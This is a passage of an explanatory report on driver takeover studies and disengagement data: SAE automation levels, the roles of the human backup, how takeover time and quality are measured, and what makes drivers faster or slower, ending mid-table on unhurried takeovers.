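# Takeover-time studies and disengagement reports as data on human response to driving automation

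## Drivers as backup for driving automation: the basic terms

Driving automation is technology that does part or all of the driving for a sustained stretch. In most cars that have it, the person in the driver's seat is the backup and has to take control when the automation reaches a limit or makes a mistake. Two bodies of data record how people cope with this. Researchers measure how long drivers take to resume control in simulators and on test tracks. Until April 2026, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California also had to report to the state how often, and why, their vehicles dropped out of autonomous mode. A safety analyst would like to use these data to estimate the probability that the human backup fails.

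A single takeover in a Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot can introduce most of the terms. According to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's review of electric cars, this system could drive by itself in dense motorway traffic and good weather at up to 95 km/h. The driver could look away from the road but had to be ready to take back control with 10 seconds' warning. Apart from these details about the system, the example is fictional.

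At second 0, the car is travelling at 95 km/h and the driver is reading a message on the centre screen. Cones close the lane ahead for roadworks. The driving automation cannot handle the closure, so a tone sounds and a red steering wheel lights up on the display. At second 1 she looks up. At second 2 her hands are on the wheel, but she has not moved it. At second 3.5, about 92 metres after the tone, she brakes too hard and the van behind nearly hits her. At second 5 she eases off and looks in the mirror for the first time, and at second 8 she pulls into the open lane. If neither she nor the car had done anything, the car would have reached the cones at second 10.

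The tone and the light are a takeover request, a signal from the automation telling the driver to resume control. (SAE International and California's regulators call it a "request to intervene".) Reading the message is a non-driving task, meaning anything the driver does while the automation drives. Her takeover time, measured from the request to her first deliberate control action, was 3.5 seconds. Looking up and gripping the wheel are earlier stages, which experimenters can time separately. Her time budget, the time between the request and the moment when it would be too late to take over, was 10 seconds, so she had 6.5 seconds to spare. The incident with the van concerns takeover quality, which is how safely she controls the car once she has it back, and hers was poor even though she took over in time.

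### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

What a driver must be ready for depends on the system, and systems are usually sorted by level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional engineering body, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and two questions separate them.

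| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road? | Who must act when the system fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The driver | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | The person in the driver's seat, after a takeover request or an evident failure |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system |

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, and the driver does everything else, most importantly watching the road. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, and the driver may look away. At Level 4, no person needs to respond. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) explain in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that when something goes wrong, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means coming to a safe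 stop. They add that stopping in a line of traffic may not be very safe for anybody, so a remote operator may still have to help.

The border between Levels 3 and 4 is less clear than it looks in the table. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, SAE acknowledged in its 2021 revision that a Level 3 car may have some automated fallback and that a Level 4 car may alert the people inside. A Level 3 car may therefore slow down and stop if the driver ignores the request to take over. The two levels differ in whether the safety of the design depends on someone responding.

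The border between Levels 2 and 3 causes more confusion, and it matters more for reading the data. The difference is that a Level 3 driver may stop watching the road. Drivers must be ready to take over at both levels, with less notice at Level 2. Mutzenich and colleagues seem to treat this readiness as the mark of Level 3 when they put Tesla's self-driving option there, on the ground that the driver must stay in the seat and respond to takeover requests. Hands-free driving does not make a car Level 3 either. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes a growing class of "Level 2+" cars that steer themselves hands-free on motorways while a monitoring system checks on the driver, who remains responsible. At Level 3 the manufacturer is liable while the system is active, and S&P Global gives this as the main reason carmakers prefer to stay below Level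 3.

SAE assigns a person's role according to what the system's design requires of them, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver. "Level 2" therefore means that somebody is supposed to be watching the road, and only observation can establish whether anybody is.

### Three kinds of human backup

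The data describe three different people, and each has different instructions.

The most common human backup by far is the supervising driver of a Level 2 car. Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 features, according to the IEA. This driver is an ordinary motorist with no training in supervising automation. Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide that reproduces SAE's table of roles, lists the driver's duties as supervising the system, intervening as necessary, deciding when to switch it on and off, and performing the entire driving task immediately whenever required. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation*, from the American carmakers' trade body, adds that the driver must be ready to do so "with or without warning".

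The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car has a lighter duty. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this person as someone in the driver's seat who is able to operate the vehicle and is "receptive" both to a request to intervene and to evident failures. Being receptive requires less than watching the road, since the user only has to be in a state to hear a tone or feel a jolt when one comes. There are still limits on what the user may do in the meantime. People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* reports that drivers in China's pilot scheme may briefly turn their attention from the road but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt. Doing any of these three things triggers a takeover request, which the driver must answer immediately.

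The test driver is a trained employee or contractor who monitors an autonomous vehicle under test and takes over when needed. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California's 2018 rules required training in how to operate the vehicle, three years of driving experience, no more than one point on the licence, no drink- or drug-driving offence in ten years and no fault in a collision that caused serious injury or death. Her vehicle may well have a Level 4 design, which is meant to work without human backup, but she is there because nobody has yet shown that the design works. Her instructions are close to those of the Level 2 driver (watch all the time, expect no warning), but she has a better record than many motorists, she has practised, and her employer may want her to step in early.

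It would be a mistake to apply a response time from one of these roles to another without an argument for why it should transfer. A test driver who takes control within a second was probably already looking at the problem, while a fallback-ready user who needs four seconds may have been reading an email.

Level 3 cars are now hard to buy. In April 2026, S&P Global found that BMW and Mercedes-Benz were selling them with very limited availability, mainly for German roads, and both makers were pulling back. The Czech article *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* (Auto.cz) reports that by November the updated S-Class and EQS had arrived without Drive Pilot. In China, the two models approved in December 2025 were available only to pilot operators when People's Daily Online described the scheme. Test drivers are still common. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with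 permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58. A driver was on board for somewhat more than half of the about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

### What sets off a takeover

The driver in the Mercedes received a request to take over. Such requests are convenient for researchers because the tone marks the exact moment from which to measure response time. Level 3 automation also depends on the user to respond to these requests.

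In a silent failure, the automation misreads a lane marking or misses an obstacle and continues without warning the driver, who has to notice the problem unaided. Takeover time is then measured from the critical event, so it includes the time the driver takes to notice it. The 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona illustrates how short the available time can be. Mutzenich and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, report that the system took 6 seconds to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and determined only 1.3 seconds before the collision that emergency braking was required. A warning at that moment would have given the test driver 1.3 seconds to respond, and she could have had more time only by noticing the pedestrian herself.

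The Level 2 driver and the test driver are responsible for silent failures. The fallback-ready user's responsibility is less clear. She must respond to evident failures, such as a burst tyre, but if the car fails to detect a stopped lorry and gives no warning, she may have nothing to respond to, because she was allowed to look away.

In a precautionary takeover, the driver takes control without a request from the car or a confirmed failure, so there is no obvious moment from which to time the response. For example, a test driver might brake because a cyclist wobbles near the edge of the lane and the car has not yet slowed. The car may have been about to brake too, but nobody will know unless someone reconstructs the scene afterwards. It is also unclear whether to count the event as one in which the backup had to act. This complicates California's data, because the state's definition of a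 disengagement covered both failures of the technology and takeovers that the safe operation of the vehicle required.

### Human error probability

A human error probability is the number of failures at a task divided by the number of times the task had to be done. Suppose 50 drivers each get a takeover request with a time budget of 10 seconds. If 3 of them do not take control in time, the human error probability is 3/50, or 0.06.

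Dividing failures by occasions is easy, but deciding what counts as each is harder. A failure could be defined as a collision, as any response that comes after the time budget has run out, or broadly enough to include near misses like the one with the van. The occasions must include those on which the driver should have acted but never realised it, which are the easiest to leave out.

An analyst can use the human error probability to estimate how often a failure gets past both the automation and the human. If the automation needs its backup once every 10,000 km and the human error probability is 0.06, this happens about once every 167,000 km. Halving the human error probability doubles that distance, and so does halving the rate at which the automation needs help. The analyst can therefore compare a better warning with better software, or ask whether the human adds enough safety to justify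 relying on her. But the 0.06 applies only to the conditions that produced it. With a shorter time budget or a silent failure, the probability would be different, quite possibly much larger.

Takeover times are far easier to collect, but their average doesn't show how many drivers will be late. For example, if all ten drivers in one group need 3 seconds, while in a second group nine need 2 seconds and one needs 12, both groups average 3 seconds. With a 10-second budget, nobody in the first group is late and one driver in the second is. With a 2.5-second budget, all ten drivers in the first group are late, but still only one in the second.

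A time budget that short can occur. The California State Assembly describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, after small rounding errors had led the software to infer a fault in its position. Anyone taking over from the driver's seat would have had less than 2.5 seconds to respond.

The analyst therefore needs the whole spread of times, especially the slowest, and must compare it with the time drivers have in real failures. Even then, a takeover time measures only when the driver acted. The woman in the Mercedes took 3.5 of the 10 seconds available and still nearly caused a collision.

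A driver may not have responded by the time the trial ends. The researcher then knows only a lower limit on her takeover time, which statisticians call a censored observation. If the researcher leaves her out of the average because she has no takeover time to record, her failure to respond may well make the average shorter.

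## How experiments measure a takeover

In a typical takeover experiment, a driver sits in a simulator with the automation switched on and works on a non-driving task. After some minutes, she gets a takeover request because the experimenter has put a crashed car or roadworks in her lane. The simulator logs the steering wheel, the pedals and the car's position throughout, while cameras record her eye and hand movements. The researcher uses this data to work out how long she took to respond and how well she drove.

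Researchers have no standard way to measure a takeover. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 automation and found that the names and calculations of measures varied so much that results were hard to compare directly. In one paper, "reaction time" ended when the driver's hands reached the wheel, and in another, it ended when the driver began to steer or brake.

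### The stages of a takeover

Researchers nearly always start the clock at the takeover request. They use an eye tracker or video to time when the driver looks away from her task and when her eyes settle on the road. They also time when her hands reach the wheel and her foot reaches the brake. Citing earlier experiments, *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) reports that drivers first look at the road less than a second after the request, put a foot on the brake after about 1.5 seconds and first touch the steering wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds.

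Zeeb and colleagues call the point at which the driver's hands and feet are in place "motor readiness". In their model, the driver works out what is happening on the road while still moving into position. A researcher who sees hands on the wheel therefore knows that the driver can steer, but not whether she has decided where to go.

The automation switches off when the driver steers or brakes or, in many set-ups, presses a button. In Cao and colleagues' review, 30 papers timed the switch-off, while 25 timed the driver's first deliberate manoeuvre. The two can differ because the automation may also switch itself off. In a 2016 experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb and colleagues gave drivers 4 seconds before the system shut down, and about 37% let the time run out. Each of these drivers has a switch-off time of 4 seconds in the data. It looks like an ordinary measurement,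 but it is a censored observation, because the system reached its limit before the driver responded.

The driver next makes the first steering or braking input large enough to count as deliberate, which marks the takeover time. She then carries out a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, which some researchers treat as finished when the centre of the car crosses the lane line. Only 3 of the 71 papers timed this step.

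The last stage is the return to stable driving, which can take much longer than all the others together. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured it in *Transition to manual*, using a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation drove along a motorway at up to 70 mph and switched off from time to time, leaving the driver to steer and control the speed for a minute. In one drive it switched off after every six minutes of automation, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. The team split the first minute of manual driving into 5-second slices and calculated for each how much the car wandered in its lane and how much the driver corrected the steering.

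Both figures were low for the first 10 seconds, rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, and settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the low early figures as a lag before drivers actually resumed control. If they are right, the car kept its lane best while the driver was doing very little, and measuring only those 10 seconds would have made the takeovers look excellent. Drivers' gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds when the automation had cut out because they were looking away, but it was fairly steady after the predictable cut-outs.

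The 40-second figure is approximate, because Merat and colleagues read it off the curves without first setting a criterion for "stable". The number of drivers behind it is also unclear. The paper reports 46 participants, 12 of whom had missing data, which should leave 34, but it gives results for 37. The statistics for lane position imply that only 20 drivers were included in that analysis. These drivers had nothing to avoid when the automation cut out, so the result doesn't mean that a driver needs 40 seconds to get round an obstacle.

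### Where the clock stops

Takeover time depends on the smallest input the researcher counts. In an invented example, a driver's hands reach the wheel 1.6 seconds after the request and turn it half a degree. At 2.4 seconds she starts to swerve, turning the wheel at 10 degrees per second. The thresholds in this table all come from studies in Cao and colleagues' review.

| Steering threshold | Reported takeover time |
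|---|---|
| 0.25° | 1.6 s |
| 2° | 2.6 s |
| 5° | 2.9 s |
| 8° | 3.2 s |

Her measured takeover time doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although her actions are the same in both. The lowest threshold counts the accidental nudge as a takeover, while the highest adds most of a second during which she was already swerving.

The most common thresholds are 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) chose them in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* because smaller steering movements only steadied the car and lighter braking barely slowed it. Other teams have counted as little as 0.036% of pedal travel as braking. In their 2016 experiment, Zeeb and colleagues used the steering wheel's speed and acceleration rather than its angle. Cao and colleagues list the same experiment under a threshold of 10 degrees,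 so even a careful review can mislead readers about what a particular time measures.

*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, found that counting any input as the driver's response gave response times of around a thousandth of a second. These inputs came from the car's vibration or from drivers resting their hands on the wheel. The team instead plotted each driver's inputs and marked the start of the first consistent movement by eye. This avoids impossibly short times, but another researcher might mark a slightly different point.

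The measured response time also depends on which control the researcher looks at. California's reporting rules did not say whether taking control meant steering, accelerating or braking, so Favaro and colleagues timed all three. The most common response time was 1.29 seconds for steering, 4.27 seconds for the accelerator and 5.11 seconds for the brake. All three figures come from the same drivers in the same takeovers, so quoting only the braking time would make the drivers look about four times slower than quoting only the steering time.

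Researchers disagree less about when to start the clock, but this choice can also cause problems. In one of Zeeb and colleagues' scenarios, the car slowed down well before a lane closure, and 10% of the drivers took over before any request came. Among drivers with no task, 36% did. Their takeover times would be negative if measured from the request, so the team did not analyse response times for that scenario. Gold and colleagues had a similar problem with manual drivers, who got no request and were timed from the moment the obstacle came into view. In one group of five, a driver acted 3.7 seconds before that moment, perhaps by accident. The group's average was 0.24 seconds with him and 1.23 seconds without him.

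Even when two papers use the same start and end points, one may report the mean and the other the median. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues give this as one reason why times from different experiments may not be comparable, along with differences in the test environment and in the stage measured. A half-second difference between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the drivers. Comparisons within one experiment are much safer, because all the drivers are timed the same way.

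### Measures of takeover quality

Many experiments measure only takeover time. Cao and colleagues excluded 21 otherwise relevant papers from their review because the papers contained no objective measure of takeover quality.

The simplest measure is whether the driver hit something. Safety analysts ultimately care about collisions, but a small experiment may produce few or none, and whether one happens can depend on luck. For example, a driver who changes lanes without looking won't hit anything if the experimenter has left the next lane empty.

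Time to collision gives partial credit for a near miss. It is the time the car would take to hit an obstacle if both kept their present speeds:

TTC = *d* / (*v*<sub>car</sub> − *v*<sub>obstacle</sub>)

Here *d* is the distance between them, and the formula applies only while the car is closing in. Researchers usually calculate it continuously from the request to the end of the manoeuvre and report the lowest value, the minimum time to collision. A higher minimum is safer. Suppose that the woman in the Mercedes, who braked too hard for the cones, had slowed to 15 metres per second and was 90 metres from them when she pulled into the open lane. Her time to collision would then have been 90/15, or 6 seconds. If that was the lowest value, her takeover would look comfortable. The van that nearly hit her from behind would not affect the figure, because *d* is the distance to the cones.

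Peak acceleration would pick up her hard braking. Acceleration here includes slowing down and swerving as well as speeding up, and researchers often combine the two directions:

*a* = √(*a*<sub>long</sub>² + *a*<sub>lat</sub>²)

The first term is acceleration along the road and the second is acceleration across it. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 5 m/s². The tyres can transfer only a limited force to the road, and near that limit the car becomes unstable. A high peak means the driver had little grip left. Braking or swerving that hard can still be the right response if the only alternative was a crash.

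For takeovers without an obstacle, researchers mostly measure how well the car keeps its lane. They may report the average or largest distance from the lane centre, or the standard deviation of lane position, which shows how much the car's position varied around its own average. The standard deviation was the most common lane measure in Cao and colleagues' review, used in 19 papers. A driver who stays exactly half a metre left of the lane centre has a standard deviation of zero, so readers need to know which measure a paper used.

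All of these measures can miss mistakes that a driving instructor would notice at once, such as a forgotten mirror check. In an expert rating, trained observers watch a recording and score the whole takeover, ideally against a fixed list of faults. The score can combine many kinds of mistake and allow for circumstances, such as when a hard stop was justified. But it depends on the observers' judgement, so researchers need at least two observers and have to check that their scores agree. Cao and colleagues included only objective measures in their framework.

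### Faster and worse

Gold and colleagues' experiment shows why time and quality need to be read together. The researchers recruited 32 BMW employees, average age 28, and told them the automation was flawless and needed no watching unless it issued a takeover request. While the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h, the drivers worked on a visually demanding task, half of them on a hand-held tablet and half on a centre-console screen, with a running score to keep them interested.

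After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up just as the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident in the driver's lane. Half the drivers were then 5 seconds from the accident, and half were 7 seconds away. They could stop or move to the middle lane, which was free. Another 17 employees drove the same route manually, with no task and no warning tone. Gold and colleagues dropped four drivers from the automated groups because they had been paying attention to the scene, and four from the manual groups because of motion sickness and technical problems.

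| Group | Drivers analysed | Average time to first braking | Average time to first steering | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 s | 15 | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.81 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 s | 13 | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.67 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 s | 5 | | | 2.89 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 s | 8 | | | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 5 seconds' notice braked about a second earlier than those given 7, but they drove worse. More of them braked, fewer checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulder, and three stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The drivers given 7 seconds used about half of the extra time to decide and the rest for the manoeuvre.

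Peak acceleration was higher with the shorter notice, but with so few drivers the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was much larger. Drivers taking over from automation had two to three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers, and this difference was significant at both distances. Drivers with 7 seconds' notice had higher peaks than manual drivers who first saw the accident 5 seconds ahead. Few drivers in either automated group checked the blind spot, so a car there could have led to a collision.

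Quick drivers are not necessarily bad drivers. The manual drivers with 5 seconds responded soonest, after 1.23 seconds with the odd case left out, and they drove far more smoothly than the automated groups. They already knew what was around them. Gold and colleagues found that a shorter time budget makes people respond sooner and less carefully. A carmaker could therefore shorten its average takeover time by warning drivers later, without improving safety.

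Drivers can also respond as quickly as others and still drive worse. In a 2016 experiment, Zeeb and colleagues had 79 drivers write an email, read a news article, watch a video or do nothing in particular while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. In one scenario, the lane markings faded in a bend and the car issued a takeover request. As soon as the automation was off, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left for 10 seconds.

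All the groups took about 1.5 seconds to get their hands back on the wheel, and their switch-off times did not differ significantly either. But over the 10 seconds of wind, drivers who had been reading were on average 28 cm from the lane centre and those who had been watching a video 29 cm, compared with 20 cm for drivers without a task. A difference of eight or nine centimetres would rarely matter on a motorway, but it suggests that these drivers were slower to get the situation under control even though their hands were on the wheel. The drivers rated the email as the most distracting task, yet those who wrote it kept their lane about as well as drivers without a task.

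The result for response time is less certain than that for lane keeping. Of the video watchers, 56% let the 4 seconds run out, compared with 36% of the drivers without a task, and these censored times could easily hide a delay. Among drivers who acted within the 4 seconds, the video watchers took 3.02 seconds on average and the drivers without a task took 1.86, but this comparison leaves out the slowest people in each group. The groups were also so small that the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between the tasks.

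Still, Jarosch and colleagues compared several studies of visually demanding tasks, including this one, and came to a similar view, that such tasks seem to affect the quality of a takeover more than its timing. An analyst who has only takeover times may therefore wrongly conclude that a task is harmless.

### Drivers who misremember what they did

Favaro and colleagues' study for the Mineta Transportation Institute suggests that drivers often can't report how a takeover went, so researchers have to measure much of it themselves.

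The team tested 40 people aged 18 to 65, four of whom dropped out with motion sickness. Participants first drove the simulator manually, then sat through up to 30 minutes of automated motorway driving. The automation then switched off at either 55 or 65 mph at the start of an S-shaped bend, with a warning sound and an icon on the centre console. The drivers had to take control and stay in their lane.

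All 36 drivers steered first, and most did so quickly, but 25 left their lane unintentionally. The median driver strayed 1.17 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.54 metres when driving the same bend manually. In this simulator, a wheel crossed the line at 0.85 metres. The drivers' largest deviations averaged 0.91 metres at 55 mph and 1.99 metres at 65 mph. Afterwards, 24 of the 25 who had left their lane told the team that the takeover had been successful.

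After the automation switched off, 28 of the 36 drivers (78%) pressed the accelerator before the brake, although they were heading into a bend. Some of this may have been reasonable, because a car slows down when the accelerator is released and drivers might want to maintain their speed. Favaro and colleagues considered this but doubted that it was the whole explanation, since one car reached almost 90 mph. Of the 28 who accelerated, 9 said after the drive that they had braked.

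This is alarming if those nine people believed at the time that they were braking, because they would have had no reason to lift their foot. But the team asked them only after the drive, so they may have known what they were doing and later filled a gap in their memory with what a sensible driver would have done. The study doesn't show which happened, and in either case a driver's own account is a weak substitute for the pedal log. Half of the participants also said they had not seen the icon, so an experimenter who relies on a visual warning alone may start timing before the driver has noticed anything.

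### Simulators, test tracks and real roads

A simulator lets researchers stage events that would be unacceptable anywhere else. In their 2015 experiment, Zeeb and colleagues hid a broken-down vehicle behind an SUV, which pulled out 1.5 seconds before it would have hit the vehicle. A convoy had just filled the next lane, so the driver had to brake. The researchers had switched off the car's collision avoidance systems and chosen the timing so that some drivers would fail. They could repeat the emergency for each driver with every vehicle in the same position, and vary how much notice drivers got by less than a second.

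The simulator also records the exact distance to every other vehicle, which researchers need to calculate time to collision, and it can log steering angle and pedal use without extra sensors. Experimenters can also measure the driver's physical responses. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes a study that monitored drivers' glances, pupils, skin response and heart rate, and used machine learning to look for signs of readiness in the moments before a takeover.

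The forces, however, come from a model of a car, and Gold and colleagues warn that their simulated accelerations may differ from real ones. A moving platform can give only an impression of hard braking, so a driver may press the pedal harder than she would if her seat belt were cutting into her shoulder. Motion sickness can also make some drivers drop out and may change how others drive. Four people dropped out of the Mineta study, and of those who finished, 94% felt at least some nausea and 31% said that it had affected their driving.

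On a test track, the participant drives a real car, so peak acceleration and braking distance can be interpreted as they would be on a road. The experimenter can also close the track to other traffic and time the takeover request precisely. But she cannot let a participant hit a wrecked car at 120 km/h, so she has to use a soft obstacle, lower the speed or put someone in the car who can step in. If that person steps in, she cannot tell whether the participant would have managed alone. Including a convoy in the next lane would require several more cars and drivers, all in the right place every time. The car also needs instruments to record distances that a simulator can read from memory.

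Some researchers study takeovers on public roads without a working automated car. They use a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person drives while the participant thinks the car is driving itself. Jarosch and colleagues describe one such experiment in which participants had to search for a shape in a closed bag on the back seat. When the takeover request came, most had to turn round and sit properly before they could drive, and they took 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for tasks that let them face forwards. A real cabin suits experiments like this, where the driver's posture matters. But because there are other road users, researchers can study only takeovers in which a slow or clumsy response does no harm.

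Researchers therefore study the most dangerous takeovers mainly in simulators, and the most realistic takeovers, those on real roads, are mostly harmless. Some studies have tested whether results from the two settings agree. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), for example, compared control transitions in a simulator with transitions on the road.

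## What makes drivers faster or slower to respond to a takeover request

Takeover times vary widely between experiments. In one, participants braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, which gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies to find out what causes such differences. Their synthesis is still the best place to start because later ones have pooled fewer studies.

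The 129 studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. Steering, braking and pressing a button all counted as taking over. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues gave every study equal weight, whether it had 20 participants or more than 100.

The 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more. In 295 of the 520 conditions, the situation was highly urgent, which usually meant that the driver would hit something within 8 seconds. These conditions averaged 2.25 seconds, while the 83 with low urgency averaged 3.95 seconds. The overall mean would therefore have been higher, even with the same drivers, if experimenters had chosen less urgent situations.

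### Three ways to compare the studies

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. In the within-study analysis, they took experiments that had tested two conditions, such as driving with and without a handheld device, and subtracted one average takeover time from the other. Little else differs between the two conditions, so the device probably explains the difference in takeover time. But each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies.

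The between-study analysis correlated all 520 averages with 18 features of the experiments. This uses far more data, but experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over sooner than drivers who only had to keep their lane. Urgency probably explains the shorter times, because experimenters tended to put such decisions in urgent scenarios and a harder decision is unlikely to speed people up.

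The third analysis, a linear mixed-effects model, estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. It also gives each study its own adjustment, to allow for peculiarities that nobody recorded. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time. For a Level 3 car with an audible request, a visual task on a fixed screen, high urgency and no other traffic to consider, the sum is:

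ln(*T*) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3) − 0.213 (sound) + 0.098 (visual task) − 0.466 (high urgency) = 0.766

*T* = e<sup>0.766</sup> = 2.15 seconds

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so adding to the sum multiplies the time. A handheld device adds 0.231 to the sum, which multiplies the takeover time by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. If the urgency were low, the same device would add about 0.9 seconds, because the starting time would be longer. This estimate follows from the form of the equation, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination separately.

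| What changes | Within-study difference | Correlation with takeover time | Model, compared with 2.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | 0.53 (time to collision) | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 0.30 | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | 0.13 | +0.20 s |
| Sound in the request | −1.41 s | 0.12 | −0.51 s |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 s | −0.11 | −0.35 s |
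| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not coded | not coded |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | 0.08 | +0.43 s |
| Older drivers | no clear effect | 0.22 | no significant effect |

The within-study figures for sound and vibration are relative to a purely visual request, and each comes from five or fewer studies. The model's figure for vibration is the effect of adding vibration to a sound.

The three methods in the meta-analysis agree on the main factors a little less than its abstract suggests. Conditions with an audible request had longer takeover times on average (2.80 seconds, against 2.33 without), whereas the other two methods found the opposite. This correlation is probably misleading, because audible requests were more common in Level 3 experiments, which also tended to give drivers more time. Only the within-study analysis covers repetition, which was not among the 18 features.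 The evidence is most consistent for urgency and handheld devices.

### Why drivers given more time take longer

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency with a distinction from Summala's review of braking times in ordinary driving. How soon a driver acts depends on both her ability to act quickly and her motivation to do so. A driver given 4 seconds' notice has to act as soon as she can, while one given 15 seconds can sensibly check the mirrors and adjust her seat first. Her longer takeover time does not mean that she has become less able to act quickly.

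Censored observations add to the effect because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the studies' mean takeover times exclude drivers who never reacted. Suppose five drivers would take 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 seconds however much notice they got. With a 10-second budget, they average 3.8 seconds. With a 5-second budget, the slowest driver crashes and is excluded, so the average falls to 2.5 seconds even though no driver reacted faster.

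The delay added by each extra second of notice is harder to estimate. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a new experiment and reviews earlier ones. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that review, takeover times averaged 1.14 seconds in experiments that gave drivers 3 seconds of notice and 3.04 seconds in those that gave 7. That is almost half a second of delay for each extra second of notice, but it compares different experiments.

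Individual experiments that vary the time budget mostly show a smaller effect. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026; preprint 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists several, including those by Clark and Feng, Huang and Pitts, Shahini and colleagues, Dogan and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues. The last column below is the change in takeover time from the shortest budget to the longest, divided by the difference between the two budgets.

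| Experiment | Time budgets (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Change per extra second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | −0.05 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | +0.01 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | +0.08 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | +0.11 s |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | +0.13 s |

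The BMW employees in Gold and colleagues' study took about 0.4 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning, but that result is an outlier. A later meta-regression of 51 studies found an increase of 1.8% per extra second, or about 0.05 seconds on a takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

These figures look much smaller than the 1.35 seconds in the meta-analysis, but most of the disagreement about time budgets disappears once the results are in the same unit. The 1.35 seconds is the average difference in takeover time between a "short" and a "long" budget, and those budgets could be far apart. Payre and colleagues compared 2 seconds of notice with 30. Their drivers took 4.3 seconds with the short notice, which was too late, and 8.7 seconds in one of the two takeovers with long notice. The difference is 4.4 seconds, or only 0.16 seconds for each extra second of notice.

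Liang and colleagues also propose that safety rises and then falls as the time budget grows. Drivers do better when they have more time than they need, but they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review gives no measurements of where safety starts to fall. Liang and colleagues use the budgets recommended in earlier papers to calculate an average reserve of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and suggest that the best reserve could be two to three times the takeover time.

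This rule is weaker than it sounds, because the 6-second reserve may mainly reflect the longest budgets experimenters tested. In 8 of the 11 papers they list, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, the only one tested, or an even longer one. For example, Wu and colleagues tested 15 seconds and recommended 15, and Huang and Pitts tested up to 7 seconds and recommended 7.

### Takeovers without any hurry

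Eriksson and Stanton's experiment removed the time pressure. They put 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at the University of Southampton, on a motorway at 70 mph. The drivers watched the road in one drive and read a magazine in another. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice either asked them to resume control or told them that the automation was available again, so each drive included about 12 takeovers. They had no obstacle to avoid. According to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), which describes the experiment in full, they were told to comply only when it felt safe.

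| Request | What the driver was doing | Median | Range |
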